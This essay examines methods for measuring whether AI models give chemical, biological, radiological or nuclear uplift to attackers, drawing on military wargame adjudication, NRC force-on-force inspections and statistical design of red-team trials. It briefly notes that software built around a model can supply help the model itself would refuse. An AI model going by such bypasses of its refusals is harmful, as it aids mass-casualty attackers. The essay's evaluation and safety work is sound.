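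Restoring the fleet was reasonable. The blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking whether it was better to leave the losing side idle for 13 days or to get 13 more days of experiment out of it. The scripted part could still show, for example, whether commanders could plan a landing while in the air, but not that the concept would defeat an enemy, because the organizers had decided what the enemy would do.

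Their conclusions were more careful than one might expect from a scripted exercise. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to take forward, and Myers wrote that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale they wanted. Myers also reported that most participants thought the exercise had succeeded in testing whether such operations were possible, but the events after 29 July can't support that conclusion.

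In an uplift study, participants may likewise complete the task in a way the researchers didn't intend. The researchers can close the loophole and start again, but should first record it as a finding.

### How umpires decide what happened

Attacks in a military exercise do not sink real ships, so someone has to decide what they would have achieved, which is called adjudication. In 1824 the Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz published rules for a wargame played on maps. Each side gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces, threw dice and looked up the losses in tables. This method, known as rigid adjudication, treated both sides alike, but it was slow, and the tables could not cover every move.

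In 1876 another Prussian officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed dropping the tables and letting an experienced umpire decide. This method, which became known as free adjudication, is quicker and can handle surprises, but the result depends on who the umpire is. Free adjudication is separate from free play, since an exercise can use either an umpire's judgment or rigid rules whether the attack is scripted or free-play. In many later wargames, umpires consult tables or computer models and overrule them when the result looks wrong.

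Rigid rules can give a wrong result every time they are applied. The models in Millennium Challenge let Blue fire 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even on a generous assumption. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in shooting down missiles.

With free or mixed adjudication, it can be hard to distinguish bias from expertise. In May 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack on Midway. The umpire, Masatake Okumiya, later recalled rolling dice for an attack by American land-based bombers and ruling that they scored nine hits and sank two Japanese aircraft carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced this to three hits and one carrier sunk, and that carrier reappeared in the next part of the game. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle a month later, but to aircraft from American carriers. The land-based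 bombers hit none of them. Ugaki may therefore have been right about the bombers and still have hidden the danger from the planners.

Researchers know little about how consistent umpires are, because two sets of umpires seldom judge the same moves independently. The two counts of Blue's losses in 2002 are an exception, but one of the judges wanted the exercise to continue, so the difference between the counts reflects that motive as well as honest disagreement.

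Expert graders play the umpire's role in uplift studies that score written plans. If one grader scores all the plans made with AI and another scores the rest, any difference in their strictness will bias the comparison. If strictness varies across graders with a standard deviation of 8 points, the bias will typically be about 11 points (8 × √2), however many plans they read. Researchers can avoid this by having each grader score plans from both groups without knowing which is which.

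Amazon's study went further by having at least two technical experts and two specialists in attackers' operations score each plan blind. The researchers brought in another expert when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points on a percentage scale. This deals with disagreement between experts, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share, because nobody carries out the plans.

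### Force-on-force inspections at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested nuclear plants' guards with simulated attacks since 1991. Until 2001 it visited each plant about once every eight years, and plant operators supplied the attackers, who might be their own guards, guards from other companies or state police officers. The quality of these teams varied, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. By late 2004 the NRC was inspecting each plant once every three years and required a mock adversary force trained to NRC standards of fitness, tactics and shooting.

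The NRC first defines the design basis threat, the set of attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defend against. Many of the details are secret. Inspectors then tour the plant, study its defences and test attacks on a model of the site. With advisers from the US Special Operations Command, they choose scenarios aimed at possible weak points. The mock attackers carry out these scenarios, so most of the search for weaknesses happens before the exercise begins.

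For safety, the NRC tells the plant in advance, and a second set of guards protects the site while the first takes part. Electronic equipment simulates gunfire. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, meaning a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Inspectors put the result into one of four categories:

- **Effective:** the guards carried out their approved protective strategy successfully.
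- **Marginal:** the attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it.
- **Ineffective:** the guards failed to show that their strategy worked.
- **Indeterminate:** something went wrong with the exercise, such as a serious failure of control, and the inspectors can't judge the outcome.

The last category would be useful in uplift studies. If a model's servers fail for a week, for example, researchers shouldn't have to call the trial positive or negative. They should define such events in advance, because otherwise they could use the category to discard results they dislike.

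The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results of 33 exercises in 2025, including those at one fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. No year from 2018 to 2025 had more than two ineffective exercises.

Guards might stop more or less than 91% of real attacks. Real attackers might exceed the defined threat and wouldn't announce themselves, but they probably wouldn't know the site's weak points as well as the inspectors do. Trends are also hard to interpret, because each plant faces a different scenario. In 2026 the NRC's staff announced a plan to cap the number of threat characteristics in a scenario, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. If the cap makes scenarios easier, plants could fail less often without becoming any safer.

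Critics have long questioned the attackers' independence. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the plants, to supply the mock force. The NRC required the attackers to be separate from each plant's guards, and the military advisers evaluated the attackers' performance independently.

The NRC is now giving up much of its control over the exercises. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) contains a proposal from NRC staff to hold two exercises per inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. If one exercise had a 30% chance of exposing a particular weakness, two independent exercises would have a 51% chance. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the commissioners chose one exercise and gave plant operators a larger role in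 writing scenarios. After 2028, operators will run the exercise and the NRC will only observe.

In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC says it expects its revised security inspections as a whole to need about half the previous resources. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compares the planned exercises to professional wrestling in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He argues that they violate the NRC's legal duty to limit conflicts of interest. His concern is reasonable because an operator that writes the attack can avoid testing its own weak points, and an observer who sees only the exercise may not notice.

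An AI developer that runs its own uplift study has a similar conflict of interest, because it can choose a limit that is easy to meet or a task on which its model does badly. An outside body could choose the tasks instead. It could also check, as the military advisers do, whether the people playing attackers were competent and tried hard, since any model would look safe if neither group made an effort.

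### RAND's 2024 red-team study

In a study published in 2024, RAND combined free play with random assignment. It assigned fifteen teams to plan biological attacks on paper using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The teams devised their own plans, and experts judged how workable the plans were. The Amazon study reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.64) with models from the summer of 2023. Because those models are now so old, RAND's design is more useful than its result.

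Fifteen teams provide at most 15 independent observations. Each team produces one plan, so its members can't count separately, and extra graders add little. Suppose the true quality of plans varies between teams with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each grader's error has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of a plan's average score from r graders is:

4 + 1/r

The variance is 5 with one grader and 4.2 with five. Adding more graders cannot bring it below 4, because the remaining variance comes from differences between teams.

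RAND's study could have missed a large effect. If eight teams had AI and seven didn't, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations, which would put the average team with AI ahead of about 94% of the teams without it. RAND also used several types of team, so there were even fewer similar teams to compare.

### The trade-off for uplift studies

Free play makes a comparison less precise because teams' scores depend on which strategy they happen to choose. Let σ_w² be the variance of scores among teams using the same strategy, and σ_s² the variance between strategies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the 5% level, each group needs about this many teams:

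15.7 × (σ_w² + σ_s²) / δ²

A scripted task removes σ_s² from the variance. If σ_w is 15 points, σ_s is 20 and the effect is 10, a scripted trial needs about 35 teams per group and a free-play trial about 98.

But a script can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. AI may help people carry out a plan, and it may also help them choose a better one. Call each possible strategy a route. Let q be the share of teams that choose a route and p their success rate on it, with an asterisk for teams that have AI. Adding over all the routes gives:

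total effect = Σ q(p* − p) + Σ (q* − q)p*

The first sum is the benefit of AI to teams that stay on the same route, and the second is the benefit of choosing differently. Here is an invented example with two routes:

| | Share choosing it, without and with AI | Success rate, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common route | 90% and 50% | 10% and 15% |
| Better route | 10% and 50% | 40% and 45% |

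Overall success rises from 13% to 30%, a gain of 17 percentage points. Only 5 of those points come from carrying out a given route better, and the other 12 come from choosing the better route more often. A scripted trial of either route would find an effect of 5 points no matter how many people took part. If the model's advice led people to a worse route, the scripted trial would overstate the effect instead.

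Amazon's study has this limitation because the organizers chose the type of weapon, the target and the budget for each scenario. The results therefore leave out any help the model might have given with those choices. Fixing these choices made the 527 participants' plans easier to compare within each field. The organizers found material uplift, as they defined it, only for radiological weapons, and changed the model before its release.

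Researchers can't solve the problem by letting teams choose freely and then comparing only those that chose the same route, because AI can affect which teams choose each route. An average team may find the better route with AI, while a team that finds it without AI may be unusually able. Comparing the two would understate how much AI helps.

### Free play first, then a controlled trial

A staged study could use free play to find the routes and a randomized trial to measure AI's effect on them. In the first stage, teams with varied backgrounds, some with AI and some without, would plan on paper with few restrictions. Experts would then group the plans into routes. A method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good roughly estimates how much the teams have missed. If f routes each appear in only one of n plans, the chance that another team would choose a new route is about f/n.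 With 30 plans and three such routes, the chance is about 10%. The estimate applies only to teams like those already recruited, so a group with different skills might find more.

Next, experts would select the routes that matter most and design a harmless stand-in task for each. The researchers would fix the rules and scoring before recruiting anyone for the trial. They shouldn't count the first-stage results as evidence of uplift, since the experts may have selected a route because AI happened to do well on it.

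The trial would need new participants, and on each route researchers would randomly give half of them AI to estimate p and p*. A separate set of people would choose a route, with or without AI, but wouldn't carry it out. This would provide estimates of q and q* quickly, because planning takes hours and laboratory work takes weeks. With 200 planners in each group, researchers could estimate the 40-point shift in the example to within about 8 points.

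The laboratory stage would be much more expensive. Three routes, with two groups of 75 people for each, would require 450 participants, and Active Site's experience suggests that even this would be too few if success is rare. Combining the two sets of results also assumes that people do as well on a route they were assigned as they would on one they chose. The researchers could check this by letting some participants follow the route they chose.

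A small free-play team should keep working during the trial, because attackers adapt and new models may open new routes. If the team finds a new route, the researchers should leave the current trial unchanged and test that route in the next one. They should also keep the list of routes secret, as the NRC does with plants' weaknesses, and publish only the overall results.

A developer may have time for only one stage before a release. Free play could then justify stronger safeguards if experts judged that a team had found a workable route it couldn't have found without the model. Finding no such route would be weak reassurance, because a different team might have found one.

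## Why self-selected attackers break the assumptions of cooperative trials

Researchers can test only people who agree to take part, and attackers don't volunteer. To apply a trial's result to attackers, a developer has to make four assumptions:

- **Comparable people:** AI changes attackers' chances as much as it changed the participants'.
- **A stable treatment:** attackers use the same AI in the same form.
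- **No interference:** one person's access to AI doesn't affect anyone else's chances.
- **Similar behaviour:** attackers go about the task as the participants did.

These four assumptions are often reasonable in medicine, but attackers can violate all of them. A patient outside a drug trial takes the same pill for the same disease as a trial participant, and usually has no effect on whether other patients recover.

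Attackers select themselves, so they may be more capable, determined or reckless than paid volunteers. They can also switch tools when a model refuses to help or gives bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that software built around a model can make it more capable and can provide help that the model alone would refuse to give.

Most trials make people work alone, but attackers can cooperate. Suppose Active Site's participants had worked in teams of five, and a team needed only one member to succeed at each core task. If members' results were independent, the trial's success rates imply that about 36% of teams with AI would have completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of individuals with AI. Without AI, the figures would be about 29% of teams and 6.6% of individuals. These team estimates are rough, but they show how much banning cooperation can lower success. One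 person with AI can also write instructions for others who don't have it, and comparing people with and without access wouldn't measure that benefit.

Attackers also behave differently from trial participants, because they can keep trying for longer than a trial lasts and can choose the easiest route. Suppose an unaided attacker has a 10% chance of success on one route and a 2% chance on another. If AI raises only the second figure, to 6%, a trial of that route will show that success tripled, but an attacker who knows the odds will stay on the first route and gain nothing from the AI. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If that is right, low success rates on harder tasks offer little reassurance.

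### Attempts, success and severity

The harm to expect from attacks is the product of three factors:

expected harm = attempts × success per attempt × severity

Severity is the average harm done by a successful attack. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, so we expect one success. If AI raises the chance to 1.3% and doubles the number of attempts, the expected number of successes rises to 200 × 0.013 = 2.6. A perfect trial of success rates would measure only the 1.3-fold increase in the chance of success.

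Trials don't measure how many people would attempt an attack outside the laboratory, because the organizers recruit the participants. AI might increase attempts by making an attack look feasible, or reduce them if people fear that a company is reading their conversations. Hong and colleagues found that more of the AI group started the tasks, which weakly suggests that AI encourages people to try. But starting a paid, harmless task is a very different decision from starting an attack.

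Terrorism researchers use similar factors under other names. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, finds that the field generally defines risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. CREATE's *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism* divides the benefits of a security measure the same way, and counts deterrence as a change in the probability of an attack. An uplift study that reports only success rates covers one of the three factors.

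Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that methods based on this product can be a poor guide to where to spend money on security. Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the factors are related. Suppose 90 of 100 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success and would harm 10 people if successful, while the other 10 each have a 9.1% chance and would harm 100. The average chance is 1% and the average severity is 19 people, so multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of 19 people in total. Calculating the expected harm for each group and adding the results gives about 92.

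AI can also change who attempts an attack. Suppose it raises the chance of success for 100 existing attackers from 1% to 2%, and draws in 400 less able people with a 0.5% chance. Expected successes rise from one to four, but the success rate among all attackers falls from 1% to 0.8%. Someone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that AI had reduced the threat.

### Exceptional people and repeated attempts

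In the example with two kinds of attacker, a tenth of the attackers account for 99% of the expected harm. Criminologists have found similar concentrations. In *The power few* (2007), Sherman proposes focusing experiments on the small percentage of offenders, victims or places that produce the most harm. Misuse researchers can recruit people with an exceptional attacker's skills, but not people with the same intentions.

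Repeated attempts also make a small chance of success more important. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1% per attempt | At 1.3% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 48.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 73.0% |

The gap between the two columns grows from 0.3 to 9.6 percentage points. AI can matter even if it doesn't improve any single attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who would have given up after 5 attempts, but makes 20 because a chatbot keeps suggesting what to try next, raises their chance of succeeding at least once from 4.9% to 18.2%.

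The formula overstates the danger if people keep failing for the same reason. A 1% success rate could mean that everyone has a 1% chance each time, or that one person in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 attempts each, 63% of people would have succeeded in the first case and only 1% in the second. Researchers need to record each person's results over successive attempts to tell these cases apart.

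Active Site let participants try as often as they liked, so its 5.2% is the chance of success over eight weeks. If each further eight weeks gave the same chance, about 27% would succeed within 48 weeks. The true figure could be higher if people learn from failure, or lower if most of them can't make further progress.

### Errors in both directions

Some differences between volunteers and attackers make a trial's success rates too low. A paid student can quit without losing much, while an attacker may care intensely about finishing. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative sample is probably impossible. They suggest that pay could imitate an attacker's motivation but mustn't be so high that it coerces people. Pay can keep people attending, but it may not make them work on a problem late into the night.

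Other differences make success rates too high. Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory and were doing nothing illegal, while an attacker would have to avoid attracting attention and live with the fear of arrest.

The measured benefit of AI can also be too high or too low. A trial in a stocked laboratory can't measure any help that AI could give in finding equipment, so it may understate the benefit. If fear of detection would stop attackers from asking a model direct questions, a trial in which people ask freely will overstate the benefit. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effects of AI in biology. Trials might underestimate these effects partly because other companies can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model.

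### Transportability and bounds

An effect measured in one population is transportable to another if researchers can calculate it there from the trial and what they know about the differences. Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2015) sets out the conditions formally. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in the mix of some characteristic z, such as training. Researchers then take the trial's success rate for each level of z and weight it by that level's share of the new population:

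P\*(success | AI) = Σ P(success | AI, z) × P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the new population. The same calculation without AI gives the comparison. Suppose a trial finds these rates:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Trained people | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The average gain is 1.45 points in a trial where 90% of participants are untrained, but 5.25 points among attackers if only half of them are untrained. This calculation works only if training is the only difference that affects success and the trial includes some people of every kind. Motivation probably also matters, and no trial includes people who intend harm.

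Nobody knows what share of attackers are trained, but the developer can calculate bounds, meaning the lowest and highest values consistent with what it knows. If training were the only relevant difference, the average gain for attackers would lie between 0.5 and 10 points. Bounds can also allow for people the trial missed. Suppose 95% of attackers resemble participants who gained 2 points, and the other 5% are exceptional people who might gain from 0 to 60 points. The average gain is then between 1.9 and 4.9 points, and the exceptional 5% could contribute more to it than the other 95%.

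A trial can give an upper bound on real-world success if every difference from reality makes success easier. The organizers would supply the laboratory, allow teamwork and expert help, and give people more time than an attacker is likely to have. If at most 5% of people succeeded with AI under those conditions, similar people would succeed no more often in reality. AI also couldn't raise their chances by more than 5 percentage points, since the gain can't exceed the success rate with AI. Active Site's trial doesn't provide this bound because it made some things easier than in reality and others harder.

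Better trials can't remove uncertainty about the number of attempts and their severity, the other two factors in expected harm. Suppose experts think AI could multiply attempts by 1 to 3 and severity by 1 to 1.5. Given the range for Active Site's primary endpoint (0.24 to 2.62), expected harm could then be anywhere from about a quarter of its previous level to nearly 12 times that level. A much larger trial might narrow the range for success to between 0.9 and 1.1, but expected harm could still be nearly five times its previous level.

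### The threshold exceedance framework

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, proposes criteria for deciding when chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift is large enough to matter. The criteria cover who may take part, which parts of an attack the study must include, and how much plans must improve.

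Participants must have a little relevant education. In biology, for example, they must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. The framework excludes complete beginners on the grounds that they couldn't act on a model's advice. It excludes skilled people on the grounds that they can already plan attacks and that including them would inflate the measured effect. Including them wouldn't inflate the effect in a randomized study, because randomization spreads existing skill across both groups. Excluding them also leaves a developer without evidence on attackers who might gain the most in absolute terms.

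In the Amazon-led test of the framework, one group wrote plans with AI and two groups wrote them with only the internet. One of the internet groups returned the next day to revise its plans with AI. This gave two estimates:

- **Generative uplift** is the difference between plans written with and without AI.
- **Revisionist uplift** is the improvement when people revise an existing plan with AI.

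Uplift counts as material only if at least one score improves by at least 10% of its scale in both comparisons. Both improvements must also be statistically significant after correcting for the number of scores tested.

The framework has three further criteria. At least 10% of the ratings must put the model's instruction at expert level, and more than 70% of plans must involve interactive technical instruction. Experts' estimates of the chance of success must exceed thresholds based on how many known plots got that far. The model counts as providing uplift overall only if it meets every criterion.

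The table gives the main results, with the historical limits in brackets. Each probability is the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from specialists in attackers' operations.

| | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
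| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not scored |

Fixing the rules in advance stops a developer from choosing a convenient definition of uplift after seeing the results. But several of these rules make it easy to miss a danger:

- **The 10% rule ignores large changes in small chances.** Biological plans written with AI got an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties from the technical experts. Even if plans without AI had scored zero, that score could not have risen by the required 10 points.
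- **Uplift must appear in both comparisons.** In at least one field, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions. An attacker can use AI in whichever way works, so one large effect should be enough to cause concern.
- **The revision estimate has no control group.** Nobody spent the second day revising without AI, so the estimate includes the benefit of four more hours' work. This error makes the model look more helpful than it is.
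- **The historical limits rest on few cases.** The radiological limit for delivery comes from 3 of 42 plots, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. No biological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so the researchers set that limit using the four that caused at least 10.

Using the lower expert average also affects the result. Operational specialists put the chance of mass casualties from biological plans at 19.6%, over seven times the technical experts' estimate. Averaging the two groups' estimates would give about 11%, well above the 4% limit.

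The framework is most useful as a common structure for studies. A developer could keep the separate criteria and, when success is rare, replace the 10% rule with a limit on the ratio of success rates. The developer should also treat a large effect in either comparison as a warning. After Amazon changed its model, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test, but a result below a threshold for detecting uplift doesn't establish that the remaining effect is small.

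### False alarms and missed dangers

Kelly and colleagues' threshold of 0.005 for new claims reduces the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% when AI has no effect. They allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also want researchers to describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant.

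Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should reverse the usual priorities and guard more against missing a dangerous model than against a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. They recommend keeping the 5% significance threshold and raising statistical power to at least 95%. They also oppose relying only on strict corrections for multiple tests, which can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results with and without correction.

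The two recommendations require about the same number of people to detect a given effect. The table compares these numbers for a one-sided test for a gain from AI.

| False-positive rate | Power | People needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 95% | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 2.9 |

If researchers adopt the stricter threshold without recruiting more people, power falls from 80% to about 46%. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. With the stricter threshold, they would raise about 45 fewer false alarms but miss about three more dangerous models. The stricter threshold would be the better choice only if missing a dangerous model did less harm than about 13 false alarms. That seems unlikely when the danger is a mass-casualty attack and the usual response to an alarm is stronger filters.

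False alarms still do harm, since unnecessary filters obstruct scientists and repeated alarms may lead people to ignore the next one. METR recommends that companies develop and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly so that models refuse fewer harmless questions. Preparing early would make false alarms less harmful, which would strengthen the case for the more lenient threshold.

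A strict evidence threshold makes more sense for a general scientific claim about AI than for a release decision. A trial can provide only weak evidence for the claim and still justify stronger safeguards.

Vaccaro and colleagues' high power protects less than it seems to, because their example of the smallest effect worth worrying about is a fivefold increase. At Active Site's control success rate, a trial with 95% power would need about 45 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 440 to detect a doubling. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial with success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If they are right, a fivefold threshold is far too high.

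### Equivalence testing

Both groups of researchers recommend equivalence testing when a study finds no significant effect. In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming that AI makes no difference, and a small, noisy study will often fail to contradict that. In an equivalence test, they start by assuming that the effect is too large to accept, and they need enough data to reject that assumption.

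The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a harmful increase and one against a harmful decrease. Researchers can conclude that the effect is small if the 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. In misuse research, only the upper limit matters. The upper end of Active Site's 90% interval was about 2.2, so the trial could rule out a fivefold increase in success but narrowly failed to rule out a doubling.

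The table shows how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of passing, if 6.6% of each group succeeds and AI truly makes no difference.

| Largest acceptable ratio | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70 |
| 2 | 360 |
| 1.5 | 1,060 |
| 1.3 | 2,540 |

The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* was too small to pass a strict equivalence test. With ten people per group, even identical average results would not have ruled out a difference of nearly 0.8 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in one group ahead of about 78% of the other.

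The limit should allow for changes in attempts and severity. If a developer can accept a doubling of expected harm, and experts think attempts could rise by 60%, success rates can rise by only 25% (2/1.6 = 1.25). If attempts could double, the developer can't accept any increase in success rates, and no trial is large enough to rule out every increase. That developer has to prepare safeguards without waiting for a reassuring trial.

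### What trials can still establish

Trials are still the best way to measure how often people succeed without AI. This baseline matters because, for the same number of attempts, a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% adds far fewer successes than a doubling from 20% to 40%. Experts disagreed widely about the baseline in Active Site's trial. Superforecasters expected 8% of the control group to complete the core tasks, while virologists expected 30%. The actual figure was 6.6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 15%, which is incompatible with the virologists' estimate for people and conditions like those in the trial.

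The trial also changed some experts' estimates of risk. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after the results, 26 had lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, 9 had raised them and 30 hadn't changed them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates became less spread out. The forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, which may partly explain why theirs moved closer together. The estimates are still judgments about attackers, but they are now based partly on a measured success rate.

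Forecasters treated success in the trial as only part of the risk. When they imagined 50% of participants succeeding instead of 5%, a tenfold increase, their median risk estimate rose roughly fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.3%. One would expect this if about a third of the risk depended on novices' laboratory skills and the rest on other factors.

A trial's findings about bottlenecks may apply to attackers more reliably than its estimate of the effect size. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the cloning task would probably have misled an attacker who asked the same question, whatever their motives. A determined attacker, though, might have checked the advice with someone else.
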